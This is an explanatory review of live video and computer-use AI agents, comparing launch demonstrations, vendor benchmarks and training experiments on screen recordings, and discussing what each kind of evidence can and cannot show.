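A large model may need several seconds to choose an action, and a small one can check the screen many times in that period. Su and colleagues pair the two in a system called NightWatch. The small model has 0.8 billion parameters and answers a fixed list of 16 questions, such as whether a dialog box has appeared, whether the target button is still there and whether the page has finished loading. Simple rules turn the answers into one of three interventions: interrupting the large model's reasoning, cancelling its planned action, or telling it that the screen is ready.

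On 100 OSWorld tasks, the watcher cut the time not spent on reasoning by 33%. The success rate was 68.0% with the watcher and 66.3% without it, a difference Su and colleagues treat as no real change. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. This modest gain suggests that most of the failures had causes the watcher couldn't fix.

The pairing loses judgement. The small model doesn't choose the agent's actions and can report only what its questions cover. A false alarm discards good reasoning, and a missed alarm allows a click based on an outdated screen.

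Cancelling stale actions also makes the agent repeat many steps when the screen changes quickly. With one relevant change a minute and a delay of 6.5 seconds, a perfect watcher would make the agent repeat about one step in ten. With ten changes a minute, it would cancel two decisions out of three, and the agent would need about three attempts for each action. Chen and Wang's method of correcting a click's coordinates avoids the repetition when only the target's position has changed. If the target is gone, such as a seat that is no longer available, the agent has to choose another one, which requires the large model.

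### Where calculation stops

These figures rule out some designs. An agent can't keep ten minutes of full-detail screen video at 30 frames a second in a million-token window without compressing or discarding most of it. An agent that takes 6.5 seconds to act can't respond to a warning that disappears after two seconds. The figures also set upper bounds on performance. If an agent has a 40% chance of receiving an image of a notification, it can't reliably report more than 40% of such notifications, however good its model is.

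These calculations set no lower bound on performance, because a model can receive a picture and fail to use it. When Wang and colleagues gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL whole videos from StreamingBench without further training, it answered 58.5% of the questions correctly. When the video arrived in segments with questions in between, the same model scored 18.1%. Training it to take notes on arriving video brought the score back to 57.4%, and neither change could have been predicted from a token budget.

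## Demonstrations and launch figures from developers

In May 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati and others, announced a model that takes in sound and video while it is speaking. The announcement, *Interaction Models* (2026), includes short videos of the model at work. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the model can speak up without waiting for a question when a friend comes into view of the camera or when the user writes a bug into code. The developer on OpenAI's forum wanted the same ability, but their model stayed silent when a person walked into the frame.

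A video of this kind establishes that the model did something at least once. How much more it establishes depends on how many attempts the developer made. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, and the developer records n attempts, then:

chance of at least one good clip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that books the right airline seat one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one successful clip in ten attempts. Even if the developer records a single attempt and publishes it whatever happens, one success is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Twenty successes in twenty attempts would rule out rates below about 86%. Developers seldom publish how many attempts they made, so viewers can't do this calculation for most launch videos.

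### How the interaction model works

Thinking Machines Lab criticizes other live systems for taking in no new input while they answer and for relying on voice activity detectors to take turns. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* explains that these detectors are much less intelligent than the model itself, so they can't handle a request to interrupt when the user says something wrong.

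The interaction model works in 200-millisecond slices, repeatedly taking in one slice of sound and video and producing one slice of output. The output can be silence, and the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that it mostly will be while the user is talking. But the model can start speaking in any slice, so no other component has to determine whose turn it is. If a pan catches fire while the model is reading out a recipe, video of the flames can reach the model within a fraction of a second, even in the middle of a sentence. If each slice carried one new image, the model would receive five frames a second, compared with one frame a second in Google's Live API.

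The schedule limits the size of the model, because a model that needs more than 200 milliseconds of computation per slice falls further behind with each one. The model in the announcement, TML-Interaction-Small, has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time. Thinking Machines Lab writes that its larger models are currently too slow to run this way.

Part of the speed comes from leaving out encoders, the large separate networks that many systems use to process sound and images before the main model receives them. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, can serve as an encoder for speech. Thinking Machines Lab instead divides each image into 40-by-40 patches and feeds them through one light layer into the main network. It trained all the parts together from scratch. The Decoder warns that this light processing could make the model worse at picking up fine detail such as text. That would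 hardly matter for spotting a burning pan, but it could matter for an assistant reading prices off a shared screen.

A model that must produce output five times a second can't also spend a minute reasoning, so it passes longer jobs to a slower model in the background, which can reason, search the web and use tools. Both models have access to the same conversation, and the fast model works the results into its speech. In one launch video, it talked about typical human reaction times while generating a bar chart. This resembles NightWatch, in which a small model monitors the screen for a large one, except that here the fast model also produces the speech and controls when the slow one is called.

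Goedecke finds the slicing itself unoriginal. Moshi, PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat were already full-duplex systems, able to listen and speak at the same time. The lab cites all three and describes them as smaller or more specialised than the commercial models it wants to replace. Goedecke says interaction models offer better real-time conversation, not the intelligence of a frontier model.

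### The figures for conversation

The lab's best-known figures are for spoken conversation. On FD-bench, a test of how well a model handles interaction, its model took its turn after 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.57 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. On a later version of the test, which scores the quality of the interaction, the lab's model scored 77.8, Google's 54.3 and OpenAI's 46.8. The lab's score is 43% higher than Google's and 66% higher than OpenAI's, though VentureBeat describes it as nearly double the scores of the main competitors.

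The lead over Google was 0.17 seconds, less than one slice. Gemini 4 Live, with a reported time of 0.39 seconds, may have eliminated that lead, but the two companies' tests aren't directly comparable.

Both rivals ran at their minimal reasoning setting for these results, which is reasonable for a test of speed because models take longer to reply when they reason more. The setting matters more on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests intelligence in spoken conversation. The lab's model scored 43.4%. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 37.6% at the minimal setting, according to a secondhand summary, *Turn-Based AI Harnesses Limit Collaboration*, and 48.5% at the highest, according to the table in *Native Interaction Models* (2026). The ranking therefore depends on the setting. The highest setting raised OpenAI's score for interaction quality by only one point, to 47.8.

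Another test required the models to use tools during a conversation. The lab's system, with its background model, completed 68% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 58% for GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest setting. Because the lab's result comes from two models working together, it is weak evidence of how capable the fast model is.

The gaps are widest on two new tests of the abilities that distinguish the interaction model. TimeSpeak includes requests such as a reminder to breathe every four seconds, and the lab's model scored 64.7% to GPT-Realtime-2's 4.3%. On CueSpeak, where the model must speak on cue, sometimes while the user is still talking, the scores were 81.7% and 2.9%. A system that waits for the user to stop talking will fail nearly all such requests, however intelligent it is.

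### The figures for vision

Only three of the tests require the model to watch anything. The first two pairs of scores below come from *Native Interaction Models*. The Charades scores come from *Turn-Based AI Harnesses Limit Collaboration* and are less certain.

| Test | What the model has to do | Interaction model | GPT-Realtime-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepCount-A | Count repeated movements as the video plays | 35.4% | 1.3% |
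| ProactiveVideoQA | Answer when the video shows the answer | 33.5 | 25.0 |
| Charades | Mark when an action starts and ends | 32.4 | 0 |

RepCount-A treats a count that is off by one as correct, but the interaction model still got about two in three videos wrong, so it is too unreliable for counting press-ups. On ProactiveVideoQA, OpenAI's score of 25.0 is the baseline for a system that contributes nothing, and the interaction model scored 8.5 points higher. The Charades score measures how much the period the model marks for an action overlaps with the actual period. If a man drinks from a glass between the 10th and 20th second of a clip, and the model marks the 15th to the 25th, the periods share 5 of the 15 seconds they cover together. This gives a score of 33, which is about the interaction model's average.

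These scores are evidence that the model can respond to video as it plays, and stronger evidence than a promotional clip, but they are too low to show that it can do so reliably. They also don't measure how well the model reads small text, the visual detail that its light processing is most likely to lose.

GPT-Realtime-2's near-zero scores are harder to interpret. In OpenAI's live service, an image doesn't normally prompt the model to speak, so GPT-Realtime-2 may have failed because it wasn't prompted at the right moment. Prompting it for the current count every second would show whether the problem was vision or timing. That would be clumsy and expensive, and Thinking Machines Lab could fairly reply that users want a model that doesn't need such prompting. But without that test, the scores don't show which model sees better.

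*Native Interaction Models* gives no Gemini score for either of the visual tests it lists. The choice of Gemini model might also have affected the comparison. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, the model does not yet support proactive audio, a feature that affects when it responds. Google offered that feature in preview on an older live model. Comparing a new product with a rival's newer model is normal practice, but the older one might have timed its responses better.

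### Who could check the results

When Thinking Machines Lab announced the interaction model, nobody outside the lab could sign up to use it. The lab promised a limited preview "in the coming months" and a wider release later in the year. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model* (2026) reported that only selected partners would get access to the preview. Outsiders could watch the model detect a friend entering the room, but they couldn't test whether it would do so repeatedly, in poor light or with the friend behind a chair.

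The lab acknowledged the need for outside tests. Eight days later, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered grants of $100,000, plus $25,000 in credits for the lab's training service. Its list of suggested topics starts with "independent, fair evaluations" of real-time interaction. Outside researchers need access to the model to run such tests on it, though not to design them.

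In July the lab released Inkling, a model that anyone could download. It is a different, larger system with 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) still refers to the interactive system as one the lab has previewed. Good results from Inkling therefore can't confirm the figures from May.

### Live models that developers can use

Google's Gemini 3.8 Live is much easier to check because developers could use it through the Live API from September. Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, call the two versions Google's most advanced live dialogue models. Google also claims that Gemini 3.8 Live processes visual information in near real time. But the launch benchmarks that ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended Thinking* (2026) reports are all for voice, so they don't support the visual claim.

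Even the voice results vary greatly with the task. The Extended Thinking version scored 97.7% on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning, but 68.6% on τ-Voice, where a voice agent has to complete tasks for a caller. On the banking version of τ-Voice, it scored 35.1%, leaving almost two-thirds of the tasks incomplete. Google presented both τ-Voice results as leading scores.

Google's documented limits are more informative about video than the launch was, because a two-minute clip would not show them. Google limits frame rate and session length, and it also ends each connection after about ten minutes, with a warning about a minute before. An app that watches for longer has to reconnect and resume the session.

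Cost can further limit what the model sees. By default, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live includes every video frame in the user's turn, even frames sent while nobody is speaking. Google suggests that developers who stream video constantly may want to send frames only when there is sound activity, to avoid extra charges. In an app that follows this advice, the model won't see a visitor who comes in quietly. A developer making a demonstration can leave the stream running, since a few minutes of video cost little.

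In July OpenAI moved ChatGPT's voice mode to GPT-Live, a full-duplex model newer than GPT-Realtime-2. The model decides several times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that it launched without video or screen sharing. OpenAI said both were coming soon and kept the older voice modes available for people who needed them. When OpenAI opened the model to developers in September, its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* again presented it as a voice model.

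OpenAI mainly compared GPT-Live-1 with its own earlier products. People preferred GPT-Live-1 to the old Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the score rose from 0.7% to 75.2%. Most of that increase probably came from GPT-5.5, which handled GPT-Live-1's web searches in the background. IlSoftware.it's *OpenAI lancia le API per le conversazioni vocali con GPT-Live-1* reports OpenAI's claim that the model improved on GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30% on a full-duplex test. By then, the version that Thinking Machines Lab had beaten in May was no longer OpenAI's best live model.

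tportal's *Bez umjetnih stanki*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes an OpenAI demonstration of live translation in which the assistant spoke unnatural-sounding Hindi with a strong American accent. OpenAI said it had optimised the model for most of the world's most widely spoken languages but didn't specify which ones. A demonstration in front of reporters is better evidence than an edited video because the company can't cut the attempts that go badly, though it still chooses what to attempt.

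### Computer-use launches in 2026

In June Google added computer use, which it had previously offered in a separate model, to its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports an OSWorld score of 78.4%, compared with 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents, hosted a public demonstration, and Google published sample code. This launch is far easier to check than the interaction model's because developers could give the model their own tasks and count the failures.

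Testers would have to decide which harness to use. Google offers businesses two optional safeguards: one asks the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task when it detects instructions planted by someone else. Without them, an agent might finish a purchase in forty seconds. With both on, it might have to wait for the user, or stop because it mistook a harmless sentence on the page for a planted instruction. A genuine video of the faster run therefore wouldn't show the speed that a company using the safeguards could expect. In September, Google still listed computer use as a preview feature of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

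The Gemini app for Mac gained computer use on 19 November. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* suggests using it to adjust the colours of a batch of photos, fill in shipping quotes from PDFs, turn figures from live dashboards into slides, and list second-hand clothes for sale. The announcement gives no success rates for these tasks. Users choose which apps Gemini can access and approve key actions. According to Appleosophy's *Gemini app on Mac gains support for computer use* (2026), the feature is available to paying subscribers in the United States.

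The app works in a separate background window and shows the user a live preview. Engadget's *Google boosts Gemini's ability to do 'repetitive tasks' on its Mac app* reports that the model sees the screen through screenshots. A person watching the preview may therefore see a brief notification that the model misses. In the dashboard example, Gemini might similarly copy sales figures for Europe at 10:00 and for Asia at 10:04 while the dashboard keeps updating. The finished slide would then compare two different moments, though it would look fine in a video.

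It can also be difficult to tell from a clip whether an agent used the screen. Google's examples include setting up 3D scenes, which would be an impressive test of mouse control. But Appleosophy also reports that Google added two 3D design programs, Blender and Autodesk Fusion, to the app's desktop connectors, which let an agent reach a program without clicking through its menus. An agent could produce a finished scene either way, so the scene alone isn't evidence of computer use. A log of the agent's actions would show which method it used.

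The same app pauses for logins, payments and sensitive actions, so its results partly depend on the user. For example, a sale may go well because the user noticed a wrong price in the preview, stopped the agent and corrected the price. To separate the agent's work from the user's, Google would have to publish how often users stepped in and how long they spent watching.

Even an honest clip of a typical attempt can mislead viewers about a product meant to repeat a task many times. Suppose Gemini prepares each clothing listing correctly 95% of the time. A video of one listing would very likely show no mistakes. But a seller with forty items would have two wrong listings to find on average, and if errors are independent, all forty would be correct only about 13% of the time.

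## Training experiments on screen recordings

A launch video shows what a finished model did at least once. Researchers can learn more from a training experiment, because they can train a model with and without a set of recordings and compare the two versions on the same tasks. Computer-use agents learn from pairs of a screen and the action a person took in response to it, but a recording contains only the screens. A video of someone booking an aisle seat shows the pointer crossing the seat map and seat 14C changing colour, but it doesn't show when the person pressed the mouse button, or whether they reached the next field with the mouse or the Tab key.

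Researchers can pay people to work with logging software running, but this is slow. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of 22,000 tasks that took six months to annotate and cost more than $32,000.

### How a model can label a recording

An inverse dynamics model compares the screen before and after a change and infers which action caused it. For example, if a K appears in a text box, the user almost certainly pressed the K key.

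Researchers first train a model to infer actions from video, using a small set of recordings with logged keys and mouse movements. They then use it to guess every action in a much larger set of ordinary videos. Finally, they train a second model, which becomes the agent, to predict the next action using these labelled videos.

The two models have different information. For a recording with T frames:

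labeller: probability of the action at time t, given frames 1 to T

agent: probability of the action at time t, given frames 1 to t

The labeller can use later frames of the recording, which makes its job much easier. Copying text, for instance, changes nothing on the screen, and Standard Intelligence points out that a labeller can identify the copy command only once the text is pasted somewhere else. The agent has to decide whether to copy before the paste happens, so it has to infer the person's goal.

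### Video PreTraining on Minecraft

OpenAI was the first to use this method on a large scale. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) chose Minecraft because so much footage of it was online. They trained a labeller on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors. On unseen play, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of video that the researchers had selected from 270,000.

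The resulting agent learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and build crafting tables, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person. It was much worse at this than the contractors, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with their 5.44. But it was a useful starting point for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. After extra training on videos of the early game, followed by reinforcement learning, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Human players given the same goal made one in 12%. Reinforcement learning that began with an untrained model earned almost no reward.

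The labeller needed little human data. Agents learned to craft only if their labeller had trained on at least 10 hours of contractor play, and the benefit of more data levelled off after about 100 hours. Baker and colleagues estimate that about $2,000 of contractor data was enough, whereas paying people to produce a labelled set as large as the online one would have cost millions.

The agent needed far more video, and began to make crafting tables only with more than 5,000 hours. It made stone tools only after training on the full 70,000 hours and then on house-building. Model size may partly explain the stone tools, because the model trained on all the video had 500 million parameters, while those trained on less had 71 million.

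Minecraft is also a single program. The agent predicted what a player would probably do next and could not take instructions. In preliminary experiments that used the videos' captions, it became only weakly steerable.

### FDM-1

Standard Intelligence's FDM-1, announced in February 2026, applies the same recipe to computer use in general. The company trained its labeller on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, about twenty times as much as OpenAI used. FDM-1 itself learned from only part of the 11-million-hour corpus cited in headlines, and Standard Intelligence doesn't say how large a part.

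The labeller receives the frames of a recording with a blank for each action. It fills in the blanks it is most confident about, uses those answers to help predict the rest, and repeats until no blanks are left. The company found that typing errors were extremely common with a simpler training method.

FDM-1 outputs key presses, key releases, scrolls and mouse movements. A mouse can move any number of pixels between two frames, which gives too many possibilities to learn efficiently. The company therefore splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, scales each to the size of the screen, and assigns it to one of 49 bins. The bins are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, because a few pixels matter when someone is closing in on a button but hardly matter when they are sweeping across the screen. With each movement, the model also predicts where the next click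 will land.

The model doesn't write out reasoning before it acts and isn't built on top of a language model, which helps with speed. In the company's set-up, the round trip from screen capture to action takes 11 milliseconds, less than the 33 milliseconds between frames, though the company had to put the processors and virtual machines in the same cloud region to achieve this. The company also kept delay low because the model was trained without any, so it might do worse on a slow remote desktop.

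The lack of written reasoning may be a handicap in work that requires planning, since recordings seldom show why people acted as they did. FDM-1's training data does include speech transcripts, mainly so that the company can later train the model to follow instructions.

#### The compression claim

FDM-1 can take in much more video than most models because its encoder uses so few tokens. Standard Intelligence reports that a million tokens hold 1 hour and 40 minutes of video at 30 frames a second:

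1,000,000 / (6,000 seconds × 30) ≈ 5.6 tokens per frame

It says that vision-language models, which read images and text, use a million tokens on one minute of such video, or about 556 tokens per frame, a hundred times as many as FDM-1. The ratio depends on which model is compared and its settings. Google's setting for dense text uses 280 tokens per frame, about 50 times as many as FDM-1, and its default for video uses 70, about 13 times as many.

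For each second of video, FDM-1 uses about 167 tokens for thirty frames, while Google's Live API uses 258 for one. Such a large saving is plausible because neighbouring frames of a screen recording are often almost identical.

Such savings are useful only if the model can still read the screen. The company tested this by having models transcribe text, and reports that its encoder learned about 100 times faster than a basic image network. It didn't publish a comparison of its encoder's reading accuracy with that of the encoders in commercial models, which would have been a harder test.

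#### Machine labels and human labels

The company also compared agents trained on machine-labelled video with agents trained on the contractors' recordings. It used six tests of its own, with 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training. The agents trained on machine-labelled video did better at hitting targets, remembering symbols and manipulating interfaces. They also improved at typing and verbal memory, but more slowly than the agents trained on the contractors' recordings. The company attributes this to errors in the machine labels. This is plausible, because a click that is a few pixels off usually still hits the button, while a single wrong letter makes a password incorrect.

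The better results on mouse tasks are more likely to come from the greater variety of the online videos than from more accurate machine labels, because the labeller learned from the contractors' logs, which record what they actually pressed. The comparison itself is also somewhat uncertain, because the company cut the human-labelled run short once the model had started repeating its data.

All six tests are internal. Standard Intelligence gave no score on OSWorld or any other standard benchmark when it announced FDM-1, so outsiders can't rank it against other agents. Its launch videos, which show the model making a gear in a 3D program and finding a bug in a mock banking app, have the same weakness as other companies' clips. The company's *A Brief Fundraising Update* reports $75 million in new funding and repeats the claim that computing power, rather than data, now limits computer use. A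 benchmark score would be a good way to support that claim.

The most informative result in the FDM-1 announcement is the driving test. The company trained FDM-1 on less than an hour of data from a car steered with arrow keys, then had it choose between left, right and neither. It compared FDM-1 with a model that had the same video encoder but no training on internet recordings. FDM-1 started out more accurate and improved faster as training continued. This suggests that learning to predict people's actions on a computer helped FDM-1 steer, beyond what the video encoder contributed.

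FDM-1's initial accuracy was only 50%, though, and a model that always chose "neither" could do better than that on a mostly straight road. Pandey, a founder of the company, said in an interview covered by TBPN Digest's *standard intelligence trains computer use models on 30fps screen capture* (2026) that FDM-1 is not a general self-driving system and that nobody should trust it to drive unsupervised.

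### Experiments with standard benchmarks

Researchers elsewhere have tested the method on benchmarks that others can run. Lu, Xu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba (*VideoAgentTrek*, 2025) and Song and colleagues at Google and Ohio State University trained agents on YouTube tutorials. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (*CUA-Suite*, 2026) published recordings for others to train on.

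| Project | Recordings | Source of the action labels | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAgentTrek | 39,000 videos | Labeller trained on logged human work | 9.3% to 15.8% |
| Watch and Learn | 53,125 videos | Labeller trained on automated web browsing | 1.9% to 13.0%; 27.3% to 31.1% |
| CUA-Suite | 55 hours, about 10,000 tasks | Logs of the actual keys and clicks | No model trained on the video |

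The success rates are for OSWorld-Verified. Watch and Learn has two rates because it started from two models of about seven billion parameters each, the general model Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5, which had already learned to use computers.

#### VideoAgentTrek

Lu and colleagues split the labelling between two models. One marks when each action starts and ends, and the other identifies details such as where a click landed or what someone typed. Together, the models extracted 1.52 million steps from the tutorials.

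The labels contain many mistakes. The first model detected 76% of clicks but only 8% of key presses such as Enter or Ctrl+C, which leave little trace on the screen. If the person in the tutorial copies a number with a shortcut, the training data will probably show the number appearing in another cell without the key presses that put it there. When people checked 500 of the second model's answers on new videos, 66% were right.

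Even so, training on the recordings improved the results. A version of Qwen2.5-VL trained only on human demonstrations completed 9.3% of the tasks, whether the limit was 20 or 50 steps per task. A version first trained on the labelled tutorials completed 14.1% with the 20-step limit and 15.8% with the 50-step limit. Lu and colleagues suggest that long tutorials, which averaged 39 steps, taught the model to keep going after a mistake.

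There are two other possible reasons for the gain. The better version trained on 26 billion more tokens, and the researchers didn't test whether the same amount of other computer-use data would have worked as well. They also had GPT-5 write a short explanation for every step, based on the screens, the action and what the speaker in the tutorial was saying, so the agent learned partly from the reasoning of a much stronger model.

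#### Watch and Learn

Song and colleagues collected about 600,000 examples without human labelling. Their software visited live web pages, clicked, scrolled and typed, and saved the screens before and after each action. The labeller they trained on these examples recognises only six actions: pressing the mouse button, releasing it, moving the pointer, scrolling, typing and waiting. It got both the action and its details right 91.7% of the time on web pages it hadn't seen.

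Their most useful experiment used the same videos with two sets of labels. The second set came from TongUI, an existing method in which a computer-use agent guesses the actions. TongUI was right 72.3% of the time on the same test. UI-TARS-1.5 improved from 27.3% to 31.1% with the better labels but fell to 23.8% with TongUI's. On a benchmark of Windows tasks, it rose from 18.1% to 24.0% with the better labels and fell to 12.9% with TongUI's. The accuracy of the labels therefore determined whether training on the videos helped or hurt the model.

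Qwen2.5-VL improved with either set of labels, reaching 5.4% with TongUI's and 13.0% with the better ones. A model with almost no computer-use skill can apparently improve by training on poor examples that make a more skilled model worse. This may be why VideoAgentTrek's error-prone labels helped, since it also started from Qwen2.5-VL.

Song and colleagues also tried giving tutorials to stronger models as examples to consult during a task, without any further training. For Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, the frames alone changed nothing:

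| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorial | 19.0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Frames | 18.4% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Frames and actions | 20.1% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Frames, actions and written reasoning | 22.0% | 24.3% | 45.5% |

Roughly half or more of each total gain came with the last row, which used reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains are also small. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so Claude's improvement of 1.6 points is about six tasks, which could be due to luck.

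Agents have improved a lot since these experiments. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists the best system at 90.2% as of August 2026. The tutorials that raised a small model's score from 1.9% to 13.0% may have taught it to find menus and buttons, which the leading models can already do. The experiments don't show whether recordings would help a leading model with the tasks it still fails.

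#### CUA-Suite

Both VideoAgentTrek and Watch and Learn turn recordings into separate screenshots paired with actions, and the agents they train work in the usual screenshot loop rather than watching continuous video. CUA-Suite keeps the video, which Nayak and colleagues recorded at 30 frames a second, logging every click and key press, as people carried out about 10,000 tasks in 87 open-source desktop programs. It has more than two and a half times as many frames as the previous largest open dataset, although the average task lasts only about 20 seconds.

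The abstract reports that current models fail about 60% of tasks on professional software, but the experiments behind this figure tested single actions rather than whether models completed tasks. The researchers gave OpenCUA-32B, an open computer-use model, a goal, the last five correct actions and a screenshot, and asked for the next action. Its clicks landed within 50 pixels of the right place 37.7% of the time, so about 62% counted as misses, though a click 60 pixels off can still hit a large button. A person who reviewed 576 of the model's steps judged 57.6% correct.

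The failure rate for whole tasks could be much higher than 60%. A model that gets 57.6% of steps right would complete a ten-step task about once in 250 attempts, if its errors were independent and it could never recover from one. Most of the errors were in aiming. The model chose the right kind of action 86% of the time, but only 52% of its clicks and other pointer actions hit the right target.

These results come from a model trained on screenshots before CUA-Suite existed, so they aren't evidence about training on video. Nayak and colleagues do call continuous video the "critical missing ingredient" for computer-use agents, but they credit this claim to a 2026 work. Their summary of that work gives the same argument as the FDM-1 announcement in nearly the same words. Standard Intelligence made the argument but didn't train a screenshot version of FDM-1 to test it.

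### Separating video from extra data

These experiments give good evidence that more labelled recordings can improve small models on the tests used, but they are a poor basis for predicting how far the improvement will go. Two projects that both started from Qwen2.5-VL show different trends. In VideoAgentTrek, the first half of the video data raised the success rate by 4.0 points and the second half by 2.4, so the gains appear to be shrinking. In Watch and Learn, the model scored 3.3% with 10,000 labelled videos, 4.9% with 25,000 and 13.0% with all 53,125, so the gains appear to be accelerating. Both trends are based on so few data points that one more could easily change them.

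It is also unclear whether the gains came from video or whether any extra data would have produced them. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same starting model on the same recordings, with the same action labels and written explanations, if any. One copy would receive every frame, and the other only the screenshot taken just before each action. If the two then scored differently on the same tasks, the difference would have to come from the frames between those screenshots.

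The two versions could use about the same number of tokens. A typical 20-second CUA-Suite task has 600 frames, which would take about 3,300 tokens at FDM-1's rate. Twelve screenshots, roughly one for each step, would take 3,360 tokens at 280 each.

The choice of tasks would matter. If the video version did better only on tasks such as dragging the corner of a shape until it looks right, that would support the argument from motion but give little reason to use video for filling in forms. If it did no better on any task, recordings would still be useful as a cheap source of screenshots and actions.

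CUA-Suite has the right kind of data for this experiment, because its logs record the true actions and anyone can extract screenshots from its video. Nayak and colleagues list the comparison as future work. But its 55 hours may be too little to settle the question. OpenAI's Minecraft agent didn't make a crafting table until it had trained on more than 5,000 hours, so a video model that showed no advantage after 55 hours might need more data.

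## Tests of live video understanding on recorded clips

Most tests of live video understanding use recordings. Researchers play a clip to a model up to a chosen moment, then ask a question without showing it the rest. For example, they might stop a cooking video after two minutes and ask what is in the pan right now. A minute later, the same question could have a different answer. Recordings let researchers give every model the same video and compare the models' answers with what happened.

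The questions cover three abilities. A model may have to recall something that has passed, such as which ingredient a cook added first, or describe the present, such as what the cook is holding. It may also have to wait for an event. If the user says "tell me when the water boils", the model should stay silent until the water boils.

### StreamingBench and OVO-Bench

*StreamingBench* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is an early large test of this kind, with five questions on each of 900 YouTube videos. Of the 4,500 questions, 2,500 are about what is visible at or before the moment of the question. Another 1,000 require the model to combine picture and sound. The rest depend on context, such as which cards are on the table now when earlier frames showed different ones. All but 250 of the questions offer four possible answers. In those 250, the model has to respond at the right moment, for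 example by writing "GOAL" when a team scores. The original evaluation used only 50 of these.

The models of 2024 couldn't take live video, so Lin and colleagues gave them the video leading up to each question as a recorded clip. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of the models at 67.1%, almost 25 points below people.

OVO-Bench (2025) has 1,640 questions, divided among the three abilities. The table shows OVO-Bench's human scores as listed in *StreamForest* (2025) and model scores from *AURA* (Lu, Bo and colleagues, 2026). AURA is an open model that watches continuously and decides when to speak. Its developers trained it from Qwen3-VL-8B.

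| Test | People | AURA | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingBench, all questions | 91.7% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 59.3% |
| OVO-Bench, all questions | 92.8% | 65.3% | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| OVO-Bench, recalling the past | 92.3% | 60.4% | 62.5% | 41.0% |
| OVO-Bench, describing the present | 93.2% | 79.8% | 69.3% | 61.6% |
| OVO-Bench, waiting for an event | 92.9% | 55.8% | 57.2% | 37.7% |

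AURA leads Gemini 1.5 Pro on OVO-Bench only because it is better at describing what is happening now. The commercial models in this comparison date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 would score.

Some papers use the name StreamingBench for its 2,500 visual questions alone, so scores reported under that name are not always comparable. *Video Streaming Thinking* (2026) reports 79.5%, which appears to cover only the visual questions, because its reported leads over GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro match those models' scores on that part. AURA scored 83.2% on the visual questions and 73.1% on the full benchmark.

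### How far four frames go

In *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding*, Shen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a video a model needs by giving ordinary models only the last few frames, sampled at one frame a second. With four frames, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.6% on StreamingBench's visual questions, compared with 91.5% for people.

The same model averaged 67.7% on the parts of OVO-Bench about the past and the present. HERMES, the best published streaming system in the comparison, averaged 59.2% with an elaborate memory for earlier frames. HERMES runs on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but that model also did better than HERMES when given four frames and no memory system, averaging 65.1%.

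Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 51.9% of the recall questions correctly when it had only the last four frames, and 44.7% when it had frames from the whole clip so far. Most of that difference came from questions that check whether a model invents things it hasn't seen. On the other two kinds of recall question, it scored two or three points higher with four frames. The whole-clip test used its own prompts and settings, so the comparison isn't exact. When the model had only four frames, it couldn't have remembered earlier ones, so it must have used evidence still on the screen, inferred the answer or guessed. A score of 52% on recall therefore doesn't mean that a model remembers half of what happened.

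In the table, AURA scores 18 points higher on questions about the present than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it is based on. But Shen and colleagues got 81.4% on those questions from Qwen3-VL-8B without additional training, by giving it only four frames. Much of AURA's apparent gain could therefore come from keeping only about the last 30 seconds of video. AURA still leads on recall, with 60.4% compared with 54.0% for the four-frame version.

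More video history slightly improved recall but made the present harder to describe. When Shen and colleagues increased the window from four frames to sixteen, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 54.0% to 56.4% on the past and fell from 81.4% to 77.9% on the present.

### Guessing the answer

A model can also score well while barely using the video. Lin and colleagues had reviewers discard questions that were answerable without it. The most direct check would be to give models the questions and options without the video and compare their scores with the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers.

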